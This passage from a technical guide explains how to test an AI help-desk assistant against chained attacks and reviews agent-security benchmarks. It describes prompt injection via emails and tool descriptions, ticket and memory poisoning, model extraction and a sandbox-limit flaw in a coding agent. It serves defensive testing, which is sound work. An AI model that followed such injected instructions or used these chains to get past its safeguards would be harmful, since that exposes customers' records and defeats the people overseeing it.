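Correlation can also be negative. If the two layers never missed the same attack, φ would be about −0.11 and nothing would get through.

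To measure φ, the company has to run both layers on the same attacks and record each layer's result separately. Its ordinary logs will not be enough, because the second layer receives only what the first one lets through. Testing the layers on different sets of attacks gives *m*₁ and *m*₂ but not φ.

The formula also requires miss rates measured with both layers in place. This matters little for two separate filters, since neither can change how the other works, but it matters a lot for two defences inside the same model. In the pruning experiment, a calculation based on the original robust accuracy would have been wrong even without any correlation between failures.

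### Where the correlation comes from

Layers can have correlated misses even if different teams build them and they share no code, because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. For example, an email that politely asks the assistant to copy in the company's auditor is harder to spot than one that tells it to ignore its instructions.

Suppose a fifth of the attacks in a test are of this harder kind. Each layer misses 48% of the hard attacks and 0.5% of the easy ones, which makes 10% overall. Suppose also that the layers are completely independent within each group. The joint miss rate is then

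$$
0.2\times0.48^2+0.8\times0.005^2\approx0.046
$$

This is the same 4.6% as before. The correlation of 0.4 comes entirely from the mixture of easy and hard attacks.

An attacker who knows this will stop sending the easy ones. The next table shows how the joint miss rate changes as the company adds more layers of the same quality.

| Number of layers | If all misses were independent | With the mixture of easy and hard attacks | If the attacker sends only hard attacks |
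|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 48% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.6% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.1% | 5.3% |

The company needs four layers to get the 1% miss rate it expected from two. Against an attacker who sends only hard attacks, even four are not enough. A joint miss rate measured on a fixed list of attacks therefore applies only to that list, and an adaptive attacker will choose different attacks.

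The earlier transfer experiments give good reason to expect models to share weaknesses, because images and jailbreaks that work on one model can also work on others, including some dissimilar ones. A company that uses one supplier's model as its assistant and another's as its filter may therefore find the two less independent than it expects. The experiments tested attacks on models' answers, not on layers of filters, so they don't give a value for φ, and the 0.4 used here is only an illustration.

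An earlier attack step can raise the correlation between two layers' misses. Suppose the company fine-tunes the assistant and its email filter on the same customer tickets. An attacker who plants tickets could teach both models to treat a phrase as harmless. The two layers might miss attacks independently when the company first tests them, then both miss every email containing the phrase a month later. LiteLLM's two-engineer approval rule failed in a similar way once an attacker had the owner's token.

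An attack can therefore change whether two layers are independent, just as it can change other parts of the system's state. When the company tests its layers, it needs to identify what they share, such as training data, a base model, an administrator's account or a stored copy of the request. It can then test the layers together, assuming that an attacker already controls the shared part.

### What another layer buys

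A second layer helps even when its failures are correlated with those of the first. In the example, it cuts the share of attacks that get through from 10% to 4.6%. If an attacker makes ten attempts, each drawn at random from the mixture of easy and hard attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% with one layer, 38% with two correlated layers and just under 10% with two independent ones. The attacker also fails more often before succeeding, which gives the company more chances to notice and close the account. Those extra chances disappear if nobody looks at the blocked attempts, or if the attacker can practise on a copy of the whole system.

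A third layer helps most if its weaknesses differ from those of the first two. In the table, a third layer of the same kind reduces the joint miss rate from 4.6% to 2.2%. A layer that also misses 10% of attacks, but independently of the first two, would reduce it to 0.46%. Even an independent layer that misses 30% of attacks would reduce it to 1.4%. In this example, an independent layer is at least as useful as another of the same kind if it misses no more than 48% of attacks.

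Two layers are likely to have different weaknesses if they use different information. An email filter and a second language model both read text that the attacker wrote, so clever wording might fool both. A rule that lets the assistant send records only to the address on the customer's account does not depend on the email's text, so no wording will get past it, though an attacker might still find a way to change the address on the account. Such rules and the other permission limits discussed earlier are useful mainly because they fail for different reasons from the model.

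The new layer also has to protect against the same harm as the existing ones. The address rule can stop the assistant from sending a record to a stranger, but not from issuing a false refund. For refunds, the company still has only its first two layers, so the joint miss rate stays at 4.6%. A single miss rate for all attacks would hide this.

Every layer also blocks some legitimate work. If two filters each wrongly stop 2% of ordinary emails, together they stop up to 4%. At a company that receives 5,000 ordinary emails a day, up to 200 customers a day get no answer. A narrow rule that rarely interferes with normal use may therefore be more useful than a third filter with a better detection rate.

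Another layer of the same kind is a reasonable choice when misses are mostly random. A language model's answers vary, so it may catch a hostile email on one run and miss it on the next. If it catches each hostile email nine times out of ten, a second run will catch most of what the first one missed. If it always catches the same nine out of ten emails and misses the other, running it again achieves nothing. The company can tell which case is closer by running the filter several times on the same attacks and checking whether the same ones get through.

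## What present benchmarks, standards and developers' reports test

The help-desk company would have far less testing to do if published tests already covered combined attacks. Some benchmarks now run several attacks together, but their usefulness to the company depends on which attack surfaces they cover, whether the effects of one step last until the next, and whether the attacker adapts to the defence.

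### One injection at a time

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each test pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to a stranger. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 such pairs, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the number of pairs as over 900. The simulated accounts change when the agent acts, so a program can check whether the money moved. This avoids relying on a model as judge, which the same injection might also mislead.

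Some of the attacker's goals in AgentDojo take up to twenty steps, but they are not attack chains, because a single injection sets off the whole sequence. AgentDojo can also score a case against several attacks, counting it as broken if any of them works. This matches the union in the image experiments, because each attack is tried separately.

AgentDojo normally puts the hostile text in the data that a tool returns. But an agent also reads a description of each tool before choosing one, which an outside supplier may have written. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) put the same text in each place in turn and tested 13 models. Gemini-3-Flash carried out the attacker's goal in 8.8% of cases when the text was in the tool's data and 74.6% when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 did so in 54.9% of cases when the text was in the data and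 6.8% when it was in the description.

Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) swapped places in the ranking when the text moved from one surface to the other. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs, so a model's rank on one surface was almost useless for predicting its rank on the other. But the extra risk was concentrated in a few models. Testing descriptions as well as data raised the highest measured rate by 65.8 points for Gemini-3-Flash, while the median increase across models was only 1.4 points.

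How well defences worked also depended on the attack surface. Repeating the user's request and marking untrusted text both worked much better against hostile data than against hostile descriptions. Nasr and colleagues needed an adaptive search to break these two kinds of defence, but here an attacker could succeed much more often just by moving the text from the data to the descriptions. A filter that also checked descriptions reduced both attacks.

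A company with little time for testing could start with the surface on which its model did worse in other settings. Results from three of AgentDojo's settings correctly predicted the riskier surface in the fourth 76.9% of the time. But Sakib and colleagues never put the injected text on both surfaces at once, so they did not measure whether two injections reinforce each other.

### Several attacks at once

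*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested direct injection, indirect injection through tool data, and poisoned memories, first separately and then together, on agents built on 13 models. It also tested a backdoor hidden in the system prompt, but only by itself. An attack counted as successful if the agent used a harmful tool that the attacker had already added to the agent's toolkit.

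They report that all three attacks together succeeded 84.3% of the time, 11.6 points more than direct injection, the best single attack. About half of this gain comes from an uneven comparison. The single-attack figure averages five ways of wording the injection, while the combined attacks used only one wording, which was the strongest for direct injection. The next table uses that wording throughout:

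| Attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct injection | 78.4% |
| Indirect injection | 28.0% |
| Poisoned memory | 7.7% |
| Direct and indirect | 79.1% |
| Direct and memory | 83.0% |
| Indirect and memory | 23.8% |
| All three | 84.3% |

The combined attack's gain over direct injection alone is now 5.9 points. If the three attacks worked independently on each model, their separate success rates would give an average of about 84% for the combination, almost exactly what the team measured. So on average, the attacks did not reinforce each other. Indirect injection was slightly less effective when poisoned memories were added.

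GPT-4o was an exception. Direct injection alone succeeded 55.5% of the time and poisoned memory alone about 10%, but the two together succeeded 88.3% of the time. If the agent would never use the harmful tool without an attack, the interaction effect is about 23 percentage points. An average across models can hide an interaction this large, so the help-desk company would need results for its own model.

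The benchmark is less informative about chains. Its simulated tools always return the same output, so calling one changes nothing for the next step. The memory test comes closest to a chain, because the team created the poisoned memories with earlier injections, using GPT-4o-mini. The 7.7% is the success rate of the later step once the memories have been planted. The benchmark also uses fixed templates for its wordings, and its models date from 2024 or earlier.

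The *DoomArena* framework (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) adds attacks to existing agent benchmarks. The tester marks which parts of the system are hostile, chooses an attack for each and defines what counts as a successful attack. In one experiment, an agent served customers of an online shop whose product catalogue contained an attack designed to extract their personal details. In the combined version, the customer was also hostile and tried to get an unauthorised refund. The two attackers had different goals, so neither attack depended on the other's result.

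With GPT-4o as the agent, the reported success rate rose from 34.8% for the catalogue attack alone to 70.8% for the combination. However, the combined figure counts only trials in which the conditions for both attacks arose, which could raise the rate even if the attacks don't interact. For example, if the catalogue attack succeeds in 35 of 100 trials and the agent reads the hostile entry in only 50 of them, dropping the other 50 turns 35% into 70%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate barely changed, from 39.1% to 39.5%. The paper reports results for the hostile customer alone only for an airline, so nobody can calculate the interaction effect for the shop.

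Both attacks also tended to succeed when a customer wanted to cancel an order and to fail when a customer wanted to return one. The team suggests that the attacks may help each other in the first case and interfere with each other in the second, but cancellations might just be easier for both attacks.

A second experiment, on a simulated discussion site, allows a cleaner comparison. Hidden instructions in banner adverts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60.5% of the time, and instructions in pop-ups 88.5%. Together they succeeded 96.4% of the time, close to the 95.5% expected if the two attacks were independent. For GPT-4o, the combined rate was 98.2%, slightly below the 99.5% expected from independent attacks. A second injection gives the attacker another chance, but there is no sign here that either injection makes the other more effective.

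Boisvert and colleagues then had a second model watch for attacks and abort the task if it found one. This monitor stopped every banner attack on the discussion site, but the agent completed none of its tasks while under attack. The defence is enough against an attacker who wants data, but not against one who only wants to stop the agent from working.

### Attacks that last beyond one session

Benchmarks published in 2026 focus more on what an attack leaves behind. Gao's MemPoison starts from 900 prototype cases and plants memories through users' messages, tool data or other agents. Its first level uses one directly harmful memory, and its second splits the harmful conclusion across several memories, like the two notes about the auditor. The second level is the closest any of these benchmarks comes to a chain, although every step is the same type of attack.

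*MemoryDojo* tests poisoning through memory in simulated tasks and stores the memory locally, so its results may not apply to commercial memory services. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) benchmarks attacks that persist after the attacker has gone.

AgentDyn, another 2026 benchmark, extends AgentDojo's approach to longer workflows in shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. According to *StepGuard* (2026), it includes some outside instructions that are helpful. A defence that ignores every instruction in retrieved text would look perfect in a test containing only hostile ones, but it would fail some legitimate tasks in AgentDyn. With such a defence, the help-desk assistant would ignore a reasonable request in a customer's email.

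### A malware detector tested as a whole

Antivirus products have combined several kinds of detector for years, but researchers usually test the detectors separately. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a three-level detector and attacked the whole system:

1. The first level compares a file with 236 signatures (patterns found in known malware) and a list of known safe files.
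2. The second uses a machine-learning model to estimate, without running the file, how likely it is to be malware.
3. The third runs the file in an emulator, and another model judges its behaviour.

Each level passes on only the files it can't classify. The attacks add harmless content to a malicious program without changing what it does, so that the second level classifies it as an ordinary program. The team started with 700 malware samples and counted an attack on a sample as successful if any of several altered versions got through.

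They compared attackers with four levels of knowledge. The table shows how many attacks the signatures stopped in the standard version of the system:

| What the attacker knows | How the attacker prepares | Share stopped by signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Neither of the first two levels | Practises on a public model of the same kind | About 75% |
| The signatures | Also avoids content that matches them | About 25% |
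| The second-level model | Practises on that exact model | About 75% |
| Both | Practises on that model and avoids the signatures | About 25% |

Knowledge of the model did not help attackers get files past the signatures. Some of the content that made a program look harmless to the model matched a signature, which led to the program's detection. A test of the model alone would have counted these files as successful attacks and so understated the security of the whole system. More generally, an earlier component can block or weaken an attack before it reaches the component under test.

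Separate tests can also overstate security, because an attacker can concentrate on the files that get past every level. Some versions of the detector make this easier. Running a file in the emulator takes about eight seconds, so the team tried letting the second level clear files it rates as very unlikely to be malware. The most aggressive version clears any file with an estimated probability of being malware below about 3.7%, so a malicious file that scores lower never reaches the third level.

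Without an attacker, that version caught about 96% of malware with a false-alarm rate of about 1%, and it was the quickest to train. However, its third level stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. That level had trained on only 3,373 files, because the earlier levels had already classified the rest. The standard version, which trains every level on all the available data and sends apparently harmless files on to the emulator, was the most robust against nearly every attacker, but it took at least four seconds per file on average, roughly ten times as long as the others.

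The attacks also slowed the system, because files that passed the first two levels went to the emulator even if the third level then caught them. An attacker could perhaps overload the detector by sending many such files, but Ponte and colleagues leave this for later work.

The team developed its attacks against only the first two levels and then tried them on the whole system, because running the emulator at every step of a search would have taken too long. An attacker who could search against the whole system would do at least as well, so the detector is probably less robust than the results suggest. The study covers only evasion. It gives its better-informed attackers what they would have gained from an earlier theft, but does not test the theft.

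### How the tests compare

| Test | Attack surfaces | Several attacks together? | What lasts between steps | Does the attacker adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool data | No, but it can count the best of several | Changes to simulated accounts, within a task | Not in the original attacks, but researchers can add adaptive ones |
| Sakib and colleagues | Tool data, tool descriptions | No | As in AgentDojo | No, the text is the same on purpose |
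| Agent Security Bench | User prompts, tool data, memory, system prompt | Yes, for the first three | Memories planted in advance | No |
| DoomArena | Users, catalogues, web pages | Yes | Changes within a session | Testers choose from a library and can add attacks |
| MemPoison | Users' messages, tool data, other agents | Several memories for one goal | Stored memories | No, the cases are prepared in advance |
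| Ponte and colleagues | The file under inspection | No, but it counts the best of several | Nothing | Yes, to the levels the attacker knows |

None of these tests poisons training data or begins by extracting a model, so none could reproduce the help-desk chain that succeeded in 12% of attempts. CoAT covers combinations of inference attacks on image classifiers, and Cascade adds software and hardware flaws, but neither measures that chain from start to finish.

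### Standards, advisories and reporting rules

Lists of attacks help a company check that it has not overlooked one. NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by features such as the attacker's goal and knowledge. Testers can use it to decide what to specify, but not to work out which attack could prepare for another. The promptware kill chain puts steps in order, but only for attacks that begin with a prompt.

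OWASP lists ten risk categories for AI agents and, according to Help Net Security, links prompt injection to six of them. One hostile email could cause harm in several of these categories, so a company cannot test the six as if they were separate attacks.

Developers also report weaknesses in security advisories, each of which usually describes one flaw. Among the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks, the workflow tool n8n had the most advisories (57), followed by Claude Code (22). A project can have more advisories because more people examine it, so these counts are a poor guide to which product is safest. They also don't show which flaws an attacker could combine.

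A flaw in OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent, shows why that matters. The agent's output could change the limits of its sandbox, the restricted area in which it runs commands. To exploit this, an attacker would need to steer the output, for example through prompt injection. A tester who tried injections but assumed the sandbox's limits couldn't change could miss the combination.

Test results also go out of date quickly. Seven of the projects release updates at least once a day, and the fastest averaged one every eight hours. If the help-desk company depended on the fastest one, it would receive about 90 new versions between monthly fine-tunings. It could not repeat a long series of combined tests for each version, so it would have to choose which changes justify a new test.

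The legal deadlines that OWASP's report highlights are for reporting incidents. The EU's DORA rules for financial firms allow four hours to report a major incident, and its NIS2 directive requires an early warning within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours for incidents involving frontier models, and California's SB 53 allows 15 days. A company hit by an attack chain may have to report before it knows how the attack began. LiteLLM needed two days to trace October's stolen tokens to a leaked master key, so a warning sent within 24 hours might have named the wrong cause.

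## How to test a system against combined attacks

No published benchmark covers the help-desk assistant's attack chains, so the company has to design its own test. Wang and Luan propose a short protocol the company can start from. Testers launch several attacks at the same time (such as a jailbreak and model extraction) or in sequence (such as poisoning followed by membership inference). They judge a defence by the worst-case attack success rate, by how much one attack amplifies another, and by how much usefulness the system loses. At least one attacker in the test must know the defences and adapt the whole combination of attacks to them.

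The protocol doesn't specify which combinations to test, how to divide a budget among the attacks, whether to measure amplification as a difference or a ratio, how many trials are enough, or what state the system should start in. Wang and Luan also call for benchmarks that model attack chains, but the experiments in their survey test one class of attack at a time.

The company can fill these gaps by working through seven steps:

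1. Define the harms.
2. Map the attack surfaces and the parts of the system's state that persist.
3. Write down what each attack needs and what it leaves behind.
4. Build a graph of the possible chains.
5. Choose which chains to run.
6. Run them with a shared budget.
7. Fix what failed, then test again.

### Harms and lasting changes

Testers need to define each harm in a way that a program can check. "The assistant sent a customer's account number to an address that isn't on that customer's account" leaves less room for disagreement than "the assistant leaked private data". The company can run the test on a separate copy of the system, fill it with invented customers who each have a unique account number, and capture the outgoing mail instead of delivering it. Searching the mail for those numbers will find most leaks, but it will miss a number that the assistant has spelled out in words,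 so someone should also read a sample of the messages to unknown addresses.

The company should count other harms, such as refunds that its rules forbid, separately.

It already has a list of attack surfaces from its single-attack tests. A combined test also needs a list of what an attack can change for later:

| What an attack can change | How long the change may last | How testers undo it |
|---|---|---|
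| The model's weights | Through several rounds of fine-tuning | Reload the saved weights |
| Documents, emails and case summaries | Until someone deletes them | Restore a saved copy |
| Passwords, access tokens and permissions | Until someone cancels them | Issue new ones |
| What the attacker knows | Permanently | Start again with a new attacker |

The changes each attack step makes must carry over to the next step in the chain, but testers have to undo all of them between trials. Otherwise, a success in trial 12 might be due to a document planted in trial 3. After a real attack, the company can't undo the copying of a model, because cancelling the attacker's account doesn't remove their copy.

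### Drawing the graph

The next table describes how the six attack types apply to the assistant before the company adds any rule about logins or outgoing addresses.

| Attack | What it needs | What it leaves behind | Can it send out a record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | A customer account and many queries | A copy for the attacker to study | No |
| Data poisoning | A customer account, and a company that trains on tickets | Altered weights after the next fine-tuning | Rarely, by accident |
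| Membership inference | Query access and some candidate tickets | Knowledge of which tickets the company trained on | No |
| Jailbreak | A customer account | Knowledge of which refusals fail | No |
| Evasion | The company's email address | An email that gets past the filter | No |
| Prompt injection | The company's email address | An assistant that follows the attacker's instructions, and perhaps a false summary in the document store | Yes |

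Testers build the graph by drawing an arrow from one attack to another wherever the first leaves something the second can use. According to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agent security, the aim is to represent every feasible route from the first compromise to the final objective.

The arrows should include help that an attack doesn't strictly need. For example, an attacker can send a hostile email without having a copy of the model, but a copy makes it easier to choose an email that works. The three levels that Liu and colleagues distinguish (preparation, execution and evaluation) are a useful checklist.

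*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) automated this work for applications made of several agents. It extended MulVAL, a program that draws conclusions from facts and rules. The facts record which agents take outside input, which agents pass data to each other and through what kind of memory, and which weaknesses each agent's model is known to have. Under one rule, an attacker can inject a prompt into an agent if the agent takes user input, its model has a certain weakness, and nothing cleans the input. That conclusion can satisfy a condition in another rule. The program starts from the rules whose conditions already hold and extends each attack path until it reaches a final goal.

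One of their examples is a trip planner with three agents. The path in its graph runs from the agent that reads the request, through the agent that researches the destination on the web, to a false recommendation in the finished itinerary. The team had written the rules with this scenario in mind, so the example shows that a graph can record a known chain clearly, but not that it would reveal one nobody had thought of.

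Gandhi and colleagues also rank the paths by multiplying the risk scores along each one. The scores rely partly on attack success rates from a database of 44 records, which the team compiled from three papers and its own attacks. Such rates can badly mislead a tester if each attack was evaluated in isolation. Suppose the help-desk testers measure 40% for copying the model, 5% for planting effective tickets without a copy, and 2% for an email to an unaltered assistant. The product is 0.04%, which would put this chain near the bottom of the list. But the same chain succeeded in 12% of attempts in the earlier example, where the attacker had a copy to guide the tickets and the email went to an altered model.

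### Too many sequences to run

If an attacker uses each of the six attacks at most once, the number of possible sequences is

$$
\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{6!}{(6-k)!}=6+30+120+360+720+720=1{,}956
$$

At 200 trials each, testing all 1,956 sequences would take 391,200 trials. Testing only the 36 sequences of one or two attacks would take 7,200. Real attackers can also repeat attacks, and allowing repeats raises the total to 55,986 sequences of up to six steps, before counting different budgets for each attack.

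**Pruning by preconditions** removes sequences that make no sense. In the table, only prompt injection can deliberately send out a record, so a useful chain has to end with it. That leaves 326 sequences. Rewording an email to get past the filter is part of writing the email, so testers can treat evasion and injection as one step. If they also decide that jailbreaks and membership inference contribute nothing to this harm, they have five sequences left:

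- email
- copy the model, then email
- plant tickets, then email
- copy the model, plant tickets, then email
- plant tickets, copy the model, then email

The last one is easy to overlook. An attacker who copies the model after fine-tuning can use the copy to check whether the tickets worked before sending anything suspicious.

Pruning cut 1,956 sequences to five, but any of the decisions behind it could be wrong. The testers were probably wrong to drop membership inference, for example, because an attacker could use it to check whether the company had trained on their planted tickets, and plant more if it hadn't. Pruning depends on the table of needs and effects, and the people who designed the system often write that table. The company should therefore run a few of the discarded sequences, chosen at random, because if one works, the table is missing something.

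**Pairwise coverage** is a standard software testing method based on the idea that many faults need only two conditions to coincide. Testers include every pair of attacks somewhere in the tests, in both orders. The six attacks form 30 ordered pairs, and testers can cover them all with two sequences, one the reverse of the other.

Those two sequences would be a poor test, though. If a record leaked, the testers wouldn't know which pair was responsible. If the third attack set off an alarm and the company closed the attacker's account, the remaining attacks wouldn't run properly, but the testers would still count those pairs as tested. It is better to run the 30 pairs separately, along with the six single attacks and a condition with no attack.

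Even then, pairwise coverage can miss a chain that needs three steps. The two long sequences contain 40 of the 120 possible ordered triples, and pairs tested separately contain none. Testers can add triples that the graph suggests to reduce this risk, such as copying the model, then planting tickets, then sending an email.

Coverage also measures only what testers tried, which may have little to do with where the system fails. Working with images, Arif and colleagues found that measuring how much of a network's internal activity the tests exercised did not reliably identify the most informative failures.

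**Assumed-breach tests** start from the state an earlier attack step would have produced. The company gives its testers a copy of the model, or fine-tunes a model on planted tickets itself, and then asks them to extract a record from it. This saves the time and expense of the earlier steps and lets testers examine later steps even if they lack the skill to carry out the earlier ones.

The result is a conditional rate. In the earlier chain, testers who begin with a good copy of the model would succeed 30% of the time (0.60 × 0.50). To estimate the risk from an attacker who starts with nothing, the company also needs to know how often attackers obtain such a copy.

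The assumed state also has to be realistic. Testers given the exact model may do better than an attacker with a rough copy, and testers given a weakly poisoned model may do worse than an attacker who planted better tickets. The testers' failure is reassuring only if they started with at least as much as any attacker within the threat model could have gained. Because the test skips the early steps, it can't show whether staff would have noticed them.

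A search that stops at its first success, like Banerjee and colleagues', can find an attack but can't measure how often it works. The company can use such a search to choose which chains to test, then run each chain a fixed number of times to estimate its success rate.

### Sharing a budget

A combined attack may do better simply because the attacker spends more on it. Suppose the company runs four sets of trials, called arms: no attack, $2,500 worth of tickets, $2,500 worth of emails, and both together. The interaction effect shows whether tickets make emails more effective. But the attacker spends $5,000 in the last arm, and might have done just as well by spending it all on emails.

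The company therefore needs a fifth arm that spends $5,000 on emails alone. If that succeeds 6% of the time and the combination 12%, the combination is the greater threat. If emails alone succeed 15% of the time, the interaction may be real, but a sensible attacker would use only emails.

Besides money, a budget should state the number of queries, accounts, planted tickets, emails and days, and the computing time. It should apply to the whole chain, so that an attacker who uses most of the queries to copy the model has fewer left for the last step. The time needed to run the test matters too. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, finding one jailbreak took an average of 123 minutes on four graphics processors. If each of 200 trials needed a fresh search, the searches alone would take 17 days on the same machine.

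### Comparing like with like

*Bridging AI and Software Security* is an example of what can go wrong when the arms of a comparison don't match. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) ran 3,250 attack scenarios on agents built with seven models, including single attacks, combinations, and chains that followed a request through the agent. Chains succeeded 91% to 96% of the time, compared with overall rates of 73.5% and 62.6% for the two ways of connecting tools. They conclude that complexity makes attacks far more effective.

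Their own formula suggests caution. It multiplies the success rates of the stages, each measured in the state that the previous stage produced:

$$
\Pr[\text{chain succeeds}]=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\Pr[a_i\text{ succeeds}\mid s_{i-1}]
$$

No factor can exceed 1, so a chain can't succeed more often than its first stage. If chains did better than single attacks, either the single attacks differed from the chains' first stages or success was defined differently. To find out whether planted tickets make an email attack more likely to succeed, the company has to send the same kind of email, with the same goal, to a model trained on those tickets and to one that wasn't.

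Gasmi and colleagues measure amplification by dividing the success rate of the complex attack by that of the simple one. A rise from 3% to 12% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.4% are both fourfold, although the first adds far more leaks. If the company reports the success rate in every arm of the test, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

Other parts of their method are worth copying. They used configurations with known weaknesses to check that their test could detect a successful attack, and well-secured ones to check that it could recognize a failed one. They ran the attacks in random order. A language model judged the results, and they compared its verdicts with those of human experts on 300 cases. Agreement was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also ran each scenario three times, which helps when averaging over thousands of scenarios but gives little information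 about any one of them. An attack that fails all three times could still have a true success rate of 60%.

### How many trials

Suppose the company runs 200 trials in each of four arms and counts leaked records:

| Arm | Leaks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2 of 200 | 1% |
| Planted tickets | 6 of 200 | 3% |
| Hostile email | 4 of 200 | 2% |
| Both | 24 of 200 | 12% |

The interaction effect is 12 − 3 − 2 + 1, or 8 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary if the company repeated the test, is

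$$
\sqrt{\frac{0.12(0.88)+0.03(0.97)+0.02(0.98)+0.01(0.99)}{200}}\approx0.029
$$

The standard error is about 2.9 points. The usual 95% range extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 2 to 14 points. The company can be fairly confident that the attacks reinforce each other, but not about how much. The calculation is approximate because three of the arms contain only a handful of leaks.

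A smaller effect would be much harder to detect. If the two attacks together had succeeded 6% of the time, the interaction effect would have been 2 points with a standard error of 2.4, so the test couldn't have distinguished it from zero. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 1,150 trials in each arm.

These figures assume that every trial is independent, which is unlikely when poisoning is involved. Training a model takes hours and sending an email takes seconds, so testers will want to send many emails to each poisoned model. Suppose they train ten models for each arm with planted tickets and send 20 emails to each model. If the tickets happened to work on one model, most of its 20 trials may succeed, and if they didn't, nearly all may fail. With a correlation of 0.3 between trials on the same model, the 200 trials carry only as much information as

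$$
\frac{200}{1+(20-1)\times0.3}\approx30
$$

independent ones. The standard error of the interaction effect rises from 2.9 to about 6.8 points, even if the trials in the other two arms are independent, and an estimate of 8 points no longer rules out zero. The company would learn more by training more models and sending fewer emails to each.

Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. Among 30 pairs with no interaction, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag one or two on average. The company should run new trials on any pair that looks dangerous before it spends money on a defence.

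### When every trial fails

Suppose the testers send the same hostile email 59 times and the assistant never leaks a record. If the true success rate were 5%, the chance of 59 failures in a row would be

$$
0.95^{59}\approx0.048
$$

This is just under 5%, so the company can exclude a success rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence. Excluding a rate of 1% would take 299 failures in a row, and excluding 0.1% would take 2,995.

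An attack that fails in all 59 trials could still have a success rate of 4%. At that rate, an attacker who can send 25 independent emails has a 64% chance of at least one success. The confidence also applies only to the attack that the testers ran and the state the system was in, not to a different email or to the same email sent after someone has planted tickets. An adaptive attacker will look for the conditions that the test left out. Adaptive attacks broke most of the 12 published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested in 2025.

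The test needs a team, or an automated search, that knows every defence and can change any step of the chain after seeing the results. The team should also be free to move its budget between steps. If the tickets aren't working, the team may do better to abandon them and use the remaining budget on emails.

The company then has to keep the search separate from the measurement. Suppose the team tries 100 emails ten times each, and each email has a true success rate of 10%. There is a 72% chance that at least one will succeed four or more times. If the team reported that email's score, it would claim a rate of at least 40% for an attack that works 10% of the time. To avoid this, the team should choose its best chain, stop changing it, and run it again from the beginning on fresh trials.

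### Fixing a chain and testing again

The graph can also help the company choose what to fix. A firm limit on a step that many chains share can stop all of them, while making the model more resistant to one email leaves the attacker free to try another.

One such limit may not be enough. Requiring the record's owner to log in stops the 12% chain but not the one through a false case summary, which waits for the customer to log in. Restricting outgoing mail to the address on the account stops both chains but leaves open the route through support staff, who could be persuaded to change that address. After each fix, the testers need to search the graph again for other routes to the same harm, not just repeat the attack that prompted the fix.

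They should also repeat the test from the state a successful attack would have left. Fixing the weakness doesn't remove planted tickets from the training data, a backdoor from the weights or a false summary from the store. A test that started from a clean system would miss these, just as it would have missed Cline's exposed token.

After adding a defence, the company also has to rerun its single-attack tests and check that the assistant still does its job. For other changes, the graph shows which chains pass through the part that changed. If the mail software is updated, the company has to retest the chains that end with an email, while the monthly fine-tuning affects every chain that depends on the model's behaviour. Some checks are easy enough to run after every change, such as whether the software refuses to send a record to an unlisted address.

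A saved set of attack chains that once worked is useful for catching old faults that return. It shouldn't replace the adaptive search, because developers can easily tune a defence to stop the attacks on a fixed list.

### What to report

A single success rate leaves out most of what the company needs to know. Here is how it might report the three-step chain, with invented results:

| What to report | Example |
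|---|---|
| Success at each stage | Good copy of the model in 80 of 200 attempts; tickets worked in 48 of those 80; email worked in 24 of those 48 |
| Success of the whole chain | 24 of 200, or 12% (95% range about 8% to 17%) |
| Cost to the attacker | 52,000 queries, 40 tickets, one email, 33 days and $900 |
| Time to detection | Staff noticed 6 of the 24 leaks, after a median of four days |
| Harm | One customer's record in each successful attempt |
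| Lost usefulness after the fix | The assistant can no longer complete 1.5% of ordinary requests |

The results for each stage show where a defence would help. In this example, preventing good copies would stop the chain as tested, but the company would still have to check how well the tickets work when an attacker chooses them using a public model instead. Testers have to measure the whole chain in complete runs, because multiplying rates from separate tests may combine an excellent copy from one test with tickets chosen using a poor copy in another.

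Time to detection is hard to measure in a lab. Testers can fine-tune the model immediately instead of waiting for the end of the month, and the staff may know they are being tested. The company should run at least a few attack chains at their natural speed, without telling the people who watch for attacks. An alert counts as a detection only if someone acts on it, and it prevents the harm only if they act before the last step of the attack.

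The harm needs its own line because two chains with the same success rate can do very different amounts of damage. Exposing one record counts as one success, and so does exposing the whole customer database. The report should also list the exact versions of the model and software, the attacker's access, and the sequences that the testers considered but didn't run.

### An objection: even single attacks are hard to measure

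Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, give reasons to doubt the value of testing against combined attacks. Researchers made slow progress on image classifiers even though they could say exactly what counted as an attack and whether it had succeeded. With language models, "harmful" output has no formal definition, almost any text could be an attack, and people still find better attacks than automated searches do. The models used to judge results also make mistakes. Developers change commercial models without notice, so researchers may be unable to repeat a result. Combining attacks enlarges the space of possible attacks, and Rando and colleagues warn that trying to solve the entire space without rigour is unlikely to be productive.

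Testers can solve part of this problem by choosing harms they can check without a judge. Rando and colleagues note that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear, such as sending an unauthorised email, and that testers can measure its success directly. They also recommend working on smaller, well-defined problems. A test with one checkable harm, a short list of attacks and a fixed budget is one such problem. The company also has advantages over an outside researcher, because it can inspect its own logs, save the state of its system and fine-tune the model repeatedly.

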